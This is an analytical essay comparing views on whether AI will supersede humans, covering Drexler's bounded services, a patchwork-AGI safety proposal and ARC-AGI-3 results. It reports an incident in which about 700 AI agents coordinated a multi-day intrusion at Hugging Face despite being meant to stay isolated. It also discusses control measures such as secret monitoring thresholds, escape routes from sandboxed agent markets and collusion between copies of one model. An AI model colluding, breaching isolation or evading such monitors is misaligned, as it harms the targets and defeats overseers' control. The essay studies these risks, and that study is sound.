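A card catalogue does nothing by itself, but the nine Claude agents in Anthropic's demonstration did research, so they seem poorly described as something like a catalogue or a price. Farrell, Shalizi and their colleagues have answered this objection in several places, though mostly indirectly.

Shalizi's 2025 essay gives the most direct answer. He argues that a prompt only selects the kind of text that is likely to follow, so telling a model to be an agent makes it produce text that would follow a description of an agent, but does not make it one. He denies that models have goals even in the sense that a thermostat does.

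That may be true of a model alone, but an agent also has a harness. A harness can run a program the model has written, report the failed tests to the model, and repeat this until the program passes. The model and harness together then keep correcting their results towards a fixed condition, as a thermostat does. Shalizi's argument also relies on the fact that pretraining fits a model to the text in its training data. As he acknowledges in a footnote, reinforcement learning from human feedback deliberately moves the model away from that distribution. Training on automatic checks can move it further.

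Farrell and Shalizi also answer that people have often mistaken social systems for agents. Farrell and colleagues suggest that people find large systems hard to think about and so turn them into characters, and that chatbots are successors to earlier characters such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit. Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to think that large models are becoming self-motivated agents. In a talk, *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell quotes Shalizi's earlier description of markets and bureaucracies as having an "implacable drive" to expand. Shalizi chose "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" seemed too human for systems that calculate constantly but are not intelligent in the way people are.

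*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), a review of research in this tradition, discusses agents more explicitly. It distinguishes AI as a mirror of culture, which researchers use to predict what people will think or say, from AI as an engine of culture, which takes part in social life. The review describes agents as a new and partly alien medium through which people coordinate, and it predicts that they will change how culture evolves. It thus acknowledges that agents do something catalogues never did, but it does not treat them as persons of any kind.

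The comparison with markets explains how a system can behave purposefully even if nobody inside it has that purpose. It is less reassuring about supersession. Farrell himself says that markets and states cannot care whether they crush the powerless. A system with a drive to expand but no agenda could still push people out of decisions, as *Gradual Disempowerment* warns. If the comparison holds, it mainly weakens Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals, which assumes a system with a final goal of its own.

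### A setting and a human setting

Even if all three claims are true and no intelligence can develop or work without tools, companions and an inherited culture, the companions may not have to be human, because machines might supply all these things for one another.

An episode from the beginning of AI research shows that people and computers can do the same parts of a computation. In January 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written a program for proving theorems in logic, but their computer had not arrived. According to Simon's account, which Shalizi quotes, they gathered Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, and gave each of them a card with the instructions for one part of the program or the contents of one part of its memory. The group proved the theorems. Shalizi tells the story to show how hard it is to distinguish a social organisation from an information-processing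 system, but it also shows that a computer could later take every person's place.

The embedded view therefore needs a further premise, about what only humans can supply, to conclude that AI will continue to need people. Clark, Chalmers and Hutchins do not offer one, and neither do Tomasello and Henrich, who were explaining human thought. The AI researcher François Chollet, who argues from similar ideas that an intelligence explosion is impossible, also lacks this premise. The other writers on AI each propose a different one.

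Farrell and colleagues argue that cultural technologies pass on beliefs and values, but somebody has to come up with them first. People can do this because they perceive a changing world, revise their ideas about it and set themselves new goals. If everyone imitated and no one innovated, there would be nothing worth imitating. If only humans could innovate, this would show that AI must depend on them, but Farrell and colleagues say an artificial system could in principle innovate one day. In March 2025 they thought all such systems were still very far from doing so. Their case for a human setting therefore rests on their judgement of the technology at that time, and better technology could overturn it.

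Farrell and Shalizi draw on how organisations work to criticise the proposal that a single vast AGI system could carry out all the tasks of a bureaucracy. Officials do more than carry out orders. The US Work Projects Administration, for example, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping unemployed people immediately, two aims with no common unit of measurement. Because no calculation can settle such a choice objectively, Farrell and Shalizi regard it as political. They add that any statistical model does well on average at the expense of doing worse in unusual cases. A human official can use a strange case to rethink what the policy means, whereas an algorithm may classify it with high confidence using the boundary it has already learned.

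The point about unusual cases supports combining systems that have different blind spots, but two different machines might be enough. The point about politics is harder to answer. If a policy is supposed to balance people's interests, those people have a claim to help set the balance, however capable the machine is. That is a reason why humans should stay involved, but a government could still hand the choice to a machine.

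Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, starts from a philosophical premise that does not depend on how capable AI is: an output can count as correct or justified only if somebody can judge it, challenge it and hold someone responsible for it. Fenoglio argues that only the humans in an exchange with a language model do this, and that a more powerful model would not change that, because what matters is having a position within a shared practice. No performance test could show that a machine has such a position, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give it one. However, a miscalculated bridge will fall regardless of who is responsible for the calculation, and humans could remain the only ones accountable for results long after they had stopped influencing them.

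*Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), by the linguist Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Rodger, makes the boldest claim. It argues that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, that AI systems process information in isolation, and that there is no evidence machines can join in collective thought. This account of human intelligence fits the work of Tomasello and Henrich well, but its description of machines is already doubtful, since the nine Claude agents shared their findings as they worked. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger could reply that exchanging findings is not the same as sharing meaning, or that the agents had no bodies, but they would then have to explain why research requires shared meaning or a body.

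Evans and colleagues expect the new social systems to be hybrid, partly because AI descends from human culture. But AI could still stop depending on that culture, as grown children can stop depending on their parents. Evans and colleagues also want humans and AI systems to check one another within institutions, because they think no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. This is again a recommendation, which a company or a government could ignore.

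Their own forecast shows the gap. They foresee eight billion humans interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents and eventually trillions, so most of the minds involved will not be biological. At one trillion, there would be 125 agents for every person. They also describe how an agent facing a very hard problem might create an internal society of different perspectives. A perspective that gets stuck creates a smaller society of its own, which disappears once it has solved its part, and none of these steps requires a human.

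## A third view, in which many AI systems surpass humans together

On the many-systems view, machines will together far surpass human ability, though no single one has to be superintelligent. The best-known arguments for this view come from the economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since developed a safety proposal based on it.

### Hanson's economy of minds

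In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a small project could build a program that improved itself until it could outdo the rest of the world combined. Hanson also thought machine ability might grow very fast, but he expected the growth to happen across a whole economy, as firms bought, copied and improved one another's work.

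His main reason was that large gains from innovation usually come from many small improvements, most of which any one organisation gets from outside. He thought a capable mind likewise depends less on one brilliant basic design than on a huge stock of specific knowledge and methods, which a project would struggle to gather by itself. A project that kept its discoveries secret could not trade them for other people's.

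Hanson used Engelbart's laboratory as a test case. Engelbart's staff used their own computer tools to build better tools, which is a version of Good's loop, yet the laboratory never got far ahead of the rest of the computer industry. Other organisations took up its ideas, including the mouse, and developed them further. Yudkowsky answered that the loop was too weak because a mouse doesn't improve its user's brain, whereas an AI that rewrote its own program would improve the designer itself. That difference is real, but it doesn't explain where the AI would get the stock of knowledge Hanson thought it would need.

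Hanson's view allows for rapid change. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years after industrialisation. Another jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to weeks or months. But other countries industrialised after Britain, and Hanson expected the leaders of the next transition to have to share its gains too.

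### Drexler's bounded services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler questioned whether a very capable AI has to be an agent. He proposed that AI would surpass humans through a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, budget and running time. For example, a translation service takes in a text and returns a translation. It might translate better than any human, but it does not need a bank account or need to keep running after it delivers the text.

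The collection becomes general once it includes services that develop other services. If somebody requests a task that no existing service can do, the development services gather data, train a model and test it. The whole collection could then learn any task that a general agent could learn, although each part does only one job. Drexler thought AI research could speed up as services automated one research task after another, and that the technology would improve rapidly without any single system improving itself.

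If Drexler was right, Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals is much weaker. Drexler also thought that people could use AI services from different developers to check one another, and that collusion between these services would be difficult.

A common objection to Drexler's report is that customers want agents. A firm with a year-long project would rather give the goal to one system that remembers what it has done than order hundreds of services separately. Developers have since built such agents, so the report has held up better as a design proposal than as a forecast. Drexler was partly right even about agents, since the software that runs one, called a harness, makes many separate calls to a model, each with a limited input and job. But the harness directs these calls toward one goal. A collection of services can therefore behave like an agent if somebody connects them this way,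 and possibly even if nobody intends it.

### A patchwork that becomes general

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) is mainly concerned with the unplanned case. It defines AGI as a system that can do any task humans routinely do, and argues that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI. In the paper's example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second agent to find market news and company filings, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth to write and run code that analyses the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

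Tomašev and colleagues expect this for economic reasons. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses use cheaper specialised ones and want software that sends each job to the right specialist. Common protocols for exchanging messages make it easier to combine agents from different developers. A patchwork AGI could form gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced a much better program for assigning the work. It might also go unnoticed, because testing any one agent would not reveal it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone.

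They propose four layers of protection, starting with the market in which the agents trade. Operators would run this market in a sandbox with controlled connections to the internet, the financial system and other infrastructure. Every agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. Before a high-stakes task, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Agents would also pay for the harm they do to others. For example, an agent that added text to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95% of the text was redundant, because redundant text makes every other agent's searches worse.

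The next layer would set minimum standards for each agent, such as a reliable way to shut it down. Human and automated overseers would then monitor the whole network for clusters of agents that were becoming unusually capable. The thresholds they used would be secret, because capable agents might learn to stay just below published ones. Outside the market, the law would hold groups of agents liable, much as it does companies, and governments could tax groups that accumulated too much computing power.

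Tomašev and colleagues think a population of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe messages between agents more easily than the inner workings of one mind. They also see three ways the plan could fail. The market is valuable only if it affects the outside world, but every connection to the outside is a possible escape route. Agents might take too many actions for people to check. And whoever captured the central infrastructure could disable the safeguards or use them as weapons.

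The layers also protect one another only if they tend to fail for different reasons. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents may be copies of one model, which would make cooperation easier. But copies would also be more likely to fail in the same way. An AI overseer built from the same model as the agent it judges could easily share that agent's blind spots.

### Debate inside a single model

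If good reasoning always involves several perspectives, even an apparently single mind might be a kind of population. Junsol Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models work this way. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Evans also worked on the paper, and he and his colleagues cite its experiments in support of their theory of social intelligence.

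The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models built from the same base models. They then used another language model to look for four kinds of conversational behaviour in the written reasoning: questions with answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliations. After controlling for length, they found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions with answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points.

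These differences alone don't show that the conversational style helps, so the researchers tested this in a smaller model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation, and they strengthened or weakened it while the model played Countdown, a number puzzle. For example, a player might make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model solved 27.1% of 1,024 puzzles without intervention, 54.8% with the pattern strengthened, and 23.8% with it weakened.

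They also trained a small model on the same game, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and it began to question itself and raise conflicting ideas without being rewarded for either. They first trained some copies of the model on example dialogues and others on example monologues. The copies trained on dialogues then learned faster, with 38% accuracy early in training compared with 28% for the others.

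This is good evidence that objections and changes of approach help a model reason, but it is much less clear whether they amount to a society. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Yubin Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) do not count a model's reflection on its own work as collaboration between agents, because one model still makes every decision. Junsol Kim and colleagues checked that their judging model could estimate the number of speakers in transcripts of human debates, but those debates really had several speakers, so the check can't establish that a chain of thought has more than one.

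The Countdown result may be partly due to a surprised model checking its work more. The intervention raised the number of checks by nearly six per puzzle, but in the researchers' statistical model, checking and similar habits account for only about a fifth of the gain. The rest includes the effects of everything else the intervention changed, so it need not be social. Junsol Kim and colleagues leave open whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Unlike the firms in Hanson's economy, the voices have no private knowledge or interests, because they share the same parameters, can all draw on the same text and earn the same reward.

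### When several agents beat one

Separate agents can work in parallel and check one another, but they also have to communicate. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect communication to cost something. Let *Y* be the correct answer to a question, *C* everything a single agent would have available, and *M* the messages that agents in a team write on the basis of *C*. The messages cannot contain more information about the answer than their source did:

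*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A single agent could also write the messages itself and use them as their recipients would have. An agent that made perfect use of *C* would therefore do at least as well as the team.

Real models often overlook things in long texts, so a team that divides up the material can still outperform a single agent. A team can also do better by using more computing. To remove that advantage, Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same budget of thinking tokens for questions that require linking several facts. At every budget large enough for useful reasoning, the single agent did best or was statistically indistinguishable from the best. Teams scored higher in some individual comparisons. For example, on one set of questions with 500 thinking tokens, a debating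 team using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 66% right, against 60% for the model alone. But the budget setting for the Gemini models was unreliable, which can inflate a team's apparent gains.

The proof applies when one agent could have all the information, but in an economy nobody does. A hospital's agent and a supplier's agent have different records, and their owners may refuse to pool them. Hanson's argument depends largely on this kind of dispersed knowledge, so the theorem does not count against it.

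Yubin Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on tasks in which agents have to act and respond to what happens. They used nine models from three developers and matched the computing budgets. The agents worked independently in one kind of team, answered to a coordinator in another, and debated as equals in a third. The fourth kind combined a coordinator with discussion among the agents.

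| Task | One agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate. Averaged over everything, teams did 0.3% worse than one agent, but individual results differed greatly. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting them. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

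Yubin Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of a task's problems. The office tasks don't fit this estimate well, and the software and command-line results come from only 20 problems per configuration. Still, a high single-agent success rate was the most robust predictor that a team would not help.

Better models will pass the threshold on more tasks, which seems to favour the successor view, but people also tend to give better models harder tasks, on which a single agent may again fail most of the time. The tests also hold total computing fixed, while the many-systems view concerns a population whose computing can grow. If the measured pattern continues, adding agents will take much more computing. A team of ten would need about 157 rounds of reasoning, against about seven for one agent. The study tested at most nine agents,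 so we can't infer from it what a million would do.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) lists the reasons other researchers have given for diminishing returns: repeated outputs, too little diversity and rising coordination overhead. Mixing models does not reliably fix the lack of diversity. In preliminary tests by Yubin Kim and colleagues, mixed teams with a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams that used only the stronger model. Mixed teams of equals did about two points better.

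### A hundred agents or one agency

Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's reply to Chollet that a hundred agents amount to one agency if they behave coherently. That is hard to deny, and the dispute is over how often groups of agents will behave that way. Hanson's competing firms would not behave coherently, because each wants something different. A team that spends its budget on needless messages would not either.

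METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reports a closer case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated an intrusion lasting several days at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

Hugging Face faced hundreds of agents acting much like a single attacker, which supports Yudkowsky. The roughly 500 agents that stayed out did not prevent the attack, so a population can do harm as a unit even when many of its members take no part. The case also counts against relying on separation alone to prevent collusion. It is weaker evidence about a population like Hanson's, because all these agents belonged to one company. Agents from rival developers, working for owners with opposed interests,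 might have had less reason to cooperate and more reason to report one another.

### Many machines without people

Even if AI systems never act as one, they may depend only on other machines, so having many of them does not by itself preserve a role for humans.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines a future economy run by emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains. Because anyone can copy a skilled worker, wages fall towards the cost of running another copy. If an emulation can do an hour of legal work for a dollar of computing, no client has a reason to pay a human lawyer much more than a dollar for the same work. Hanson therefore expects ordinary humans to stop working and live on their investments, if they have any. This economy would contain many different minds, all descended from human ones, but it would not need human workers and would only have to respect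 humans' property.

Competition between AI systems could still help people for a time. Rival systems may expose one another's errors, and a person who distrusts one can turn to another. However, competition does not create demand for human work. Haulage firms competed, but they all replaced their horses once lorries were cheaper.

Tomašev and colleagues expect humans in a mature economy of agents mainly to orchestrate and verify work. Both jobs look insecure, because they also describe automated orchestrators and warn that agents may act too often for people to check. They also consider a patchwork that includes humans, in which a group of agents might set its own objectives and hire people only for narrow expert tasks or for physical work it could not do itself. The two sides would be interdependent in a sense, since the agents would need the workers and might well pay them, but the workers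 would have no say in what the work was for. This is one way people could gradually lose influence, as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, while still having jobs, though those jobs would last only until a machine could do them more cheaply.

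## Can a machine surpass humans in general, or only at particular problems?

Deep Blue beat the best human chess player but could do nothing else. The successor view requires a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything they do. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet argued that this idea rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence, because every intelligence fits some particular situation. Yudkowsky wrote an almost passage-by-passage reply for MIRI.

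### Chollet's argument

Chollet compares improving only the brain to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory, which does not make the factory produce more. A brain works together with a body, an upbringing and a set of problems. He doubts that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because it is built to work with hands, a mouth that can suck, and eyes in a moving head. He adds that children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, do not develop human intelligence.

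Chollet also argues that if the brain mainly determined what someone could achieve, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable and take over the world, which they do not. In the passages that MIRI quotes, he concludes that the main limit is people's surroundings. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. He sees no sign that even modern surroundings offer more than human brains can use, so he expects a superhuman brain in a human body today to achieve about as much as a smart person does.

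Chollet's 2017 essay denied that general intelligence exists, but he now lists it on his website among his main research aims. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* largely reconciles the two positions. It defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and treats a system as general only relative to some range of tasks, such as those humans can learn. A machine could then match or surpass humans in general, if "in general" means across the range of tasks humans can learn.

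According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), he said in September 2026 that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he now expects AGI sooner. This is compatible with the argument about explosions, since AGI could arrive early and still be limited by its surroundings.

### No free lunch

Chollet's most sweeping argument rests on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search problems in 1997. The theorem implies that no problem-solving method beats chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems. Suppose that all sequences of coin tosses are equally likely. Even after a thousand heads in a row, the next toss is as likely to be tails as heads, so no method of predicting it will be right more than half the time.

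But an average over all possible problems gives nearly all the weight to problems without any pattern, where the past doesn't help predict the future, whereas real problems have patterns. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and was annoyed to see Chollet use it to derive limits on AI.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with Laplace's rule of succession, an old method for predicting a coin that may be biased. Someone who uses the rule starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After *M* heads and *N* tails, they predict heads with probability

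*P*(heads) = (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Before any tosses, this gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it still gives tails a probability of 1/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about 2/3.

Someone who knew from the start that the coin lands heads 73% of the time would predict it better at first, but someone using Laplace's rule would nearly catch up within a couple of hundred tosses. The rule would work just as well for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, which someone who always expects 73% would predict very badly. If the coin is fair, the rule's predictions are only slightly worse than assuming 50% from the start.

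However, Laplace's rule uses only the numbers of heads and tails, not their order. Suppose 16 tosses have strictly alternated, beginning with heads. The rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss, while most people would confidently predict heads. In a world that contains such patterns, people are therefore more general predictors than Laplace's rule, which is more general than a fixed guess of 73%.

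This shows that one method can be more general than another, even though neither is best at every problem. How far this ordering extends above humans is a separate question.

### A formula for general intelligence

Yudkowsky puts Solomonoff induction at the top of his ordering. This method predicts from every computer program that could have produced the observations, giving more weight to shorter programs. It can learn any pattern that a short program generates, but no real computer could carry it out.

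Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used a similar weighting in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) to define intelligence for any agent, human or machine:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, which the formula treats as a rule for choosing the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate.
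- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment on some chosen reference machine.
- Υ(*π*) is the agent's intelligence.

An agent scores well if it earns high rewards in many environments, and simple environments count for more. One with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, while one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. (Real programs are much longer.)

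The formula's scores depend on the choice of reference machine, because a program can be short in one programming language and long in another. This is a difficulty for the successor view, which needs the single scale that the formula seems to provide, with humans somewhere on it and room above them. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in the simpler of these two environments and 0.1 in the other, while agent B earns the reverse. Counting only these two environments, A scores about 0.113 and B about 0.013. On a reference machine that swaps the program lengths, the scores swap too, and B ranks as the more intelligent agent.

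Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any agent a computer can run, even one that repeats the same action forever, some reference machine gives it nearly the highest possible score. The choice of machine also affects AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which chooses actions that maximise expected reward under the same kind of weighting. With a badly chosen machine, AIXI expects any departure from some fixed behaviour to end in a permanent reward of zero, so it never tries anything else and never learns that it was wrong.

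These reference machines are contrived. The length of a program that translates between any two machines also limits how much their weights can differ. But even a 100-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Anyone who wants to put all agents on one scale must therefore first decide which environments matter most. Yudkowsky avoids this by comparing methods on the sorts of problems the real world tends to produce, but that gives him only an informal ordering, without numbers.

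### The chimpanzee comparison

In the reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky tests Chollet's claims by applying them to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is also one part of a larger system, and no chimpanzee has built a rocket. Humans have walked on the Moon, but someone who knew only chimpanzees and reasoned as Chollet does would have concluded that no brain could achieve much more than a clever chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky asks why an argument that fails for humans should succeed for machines.

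If a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, and half the population had each part, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. That is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts strongly, so Yudkowsky infers that people, including exceptional ones, share nearly all their complex mental machinery. John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, did not have a brain a hundred times larger than average or a million times faster, so we can't learn from his life what such a brain would achieve.

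A defender of the embedded view can answer that a culture reached the Moon, which no individual human brain could have done. In the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, young children were no better than chimpanzees at physical problems but far better at learning from others. If the human advantage comes from being able to accumulate culture at all, it may be a threshold that a species crosses once, and a brain well beyond it might not bring a second jump of the same size. However, chimpanzees raised in human homes did not acquire human language, so brains must have been a bottleneck at least once.

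Yudkowsky grants that any mind needs experience of its surroundings before it can act well in them, but he objects to inferring that it needs a lot. Needing three days to learn to control an octopus's body would hardly limit an AI, though needing thirty years would. He also rejects children raised in the wild as evidence of how much a mind has to absorb from a culture. Nearly all human children have grown up among people, so natural selection did not favor an ability to develop alone. Human vision similarly needs light in childhood to develop properly, but an engineer could design a visual system that does not.

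His main example of a machine that needed little time is AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go at a superhuman level in three days. A program can easily play Go against itself millions of times, but nobody can test a new drug or a new law that way. Neither man's general argument can establish how much experience a machine needs, so it has to be measured for each kind of problem.

### One scale or many abilities

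A machine might become far more capable than people without moving up any single scale of intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) criticise the "linear model", in which AI progresses from narrow ability to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence.

They ask the reader to imagine listing every kind of mental task, weighting each, and combining a system's results into one score. One set of weights might put the system's intelligence at 3.56, while an equally plausible set gives a very different result. Leike and Hutter's theorem shows the same dependence on weights in a precise setting.

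Human-level intelligence is a poor reference point on such a scale because human abilities are themselves uneven. People are good at recognising objects in a cluttered room and bad at holding many things in mind or doing long calculations. An IQ test doesn't solve the problem because, Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, language models can score above the human average without having the broader ability that a high score may indicate in humans.

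They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that is superhuman in some fields and worse than humans in others. Even where it excels, they expect it to sometimes make mistakes that few people would make. So neither a brilliant test result nor a ridiculous error is enough to show whether a system has broad ability.

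A machine might still surpass humans in general. If it did better than people at every task, it would rank higher however the tasks were weighted. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires nearly this, a lead in virtually all domains, and does not need a scale. The weights matter when the machine is better at some tasks and worse at others, which is also when people argue about whether AI has reached the human level.

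Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that the intelligence explosion argument also requires some way to rank intelligences, because intelligence cannot grow exponentially without one. Chalmers's version of the argument mostly avoids this difficulty because it needs only one capacity that amplifies itself.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet created the ARC tests to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen before. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many levels the player solves and how many actions it takes compared with humans.

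The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said that even the top models scored below 1%, and that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. The improvement came within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day.

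The Standard harness, which gave the lower score, lets a model keep the notes it writes as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses the record when it grows long. Switching to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored more than 98% at both settings.

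OpenAI had found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and compressing long records tripled its scores. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved anything beyond the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

Chollet can fairly cite these results in support of his 2017 essay, because the same model performed very differently in different surroundings. But the surroundings that helped were memory software, and no human advised the model during the game. Astra's best run with the Provider Adapter also cost less than its best run with the Standard harness, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

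Astra's play also suggests that it was not only repeating memorised answers. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and that it wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own shorthand. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Training on similar games may have helped, but Astra still had to work out the rules of each new one.

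By November, systems from three companies were close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The list also shows how poorly the older ARC tests, which use static puzzles, predicted success on the new one:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
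| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 look almost equally intelligent on the older tests, but one of them can hardly play the new games, which is the sort of unevenness Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict. Some of the gap may come from the harnesses, which the list does not name. Astra's score on the list is 99.95%, so the list's scores are not comparable with the 62.7% from the Standard harness. Supporters of the successor view can cite the last row, where OpenAI's newest model has or shares the highest score on all three tests. They can also cite the pace of change, since Astra came out less than two months after GPT-5.6 and did far better at the games even with the Standard harness.

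ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI. According to Live Science, its organisers stress that the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so a player who has found the right rules can trust them completely. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about language models, calls Astra's ability to build symbolic models impressive. But he says outsiders don't know how robust it is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks.

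Results from office work are less striking. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports right on all five attempts. One question was how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport.

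That is a strict standard. A system that answered each question correctly 91% of the time, with independent errors, would meet it on only about 62% of the questions. Neither report gives a human score, so these results show that the models are uneven, but not that people do the work better.

### One person or a civilisation

The human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is the combined result of a group, not any one person's score. According to a passage from the test's technical report, reposted on the forum Elektrine, ten people tried each game, and a game was eligible if at least two of them solved it completely. Many were solved by six or more. A typical person would probably fail some of the games, so a machine could do better than most people and still score below 100%.

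Chollet would compare the machine with civilisation as a whole. He argues that civilisation will create superhuman AI, and that such an AI will be no more able to build a better one by itself than any of us are. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish "intelligence", the mental capacity of an individual, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems, for example with technology. Human intelligence has changed little over history, while human techne has grown enormously. A machine could thus have more intelligence than any person but much less techne than humanity.

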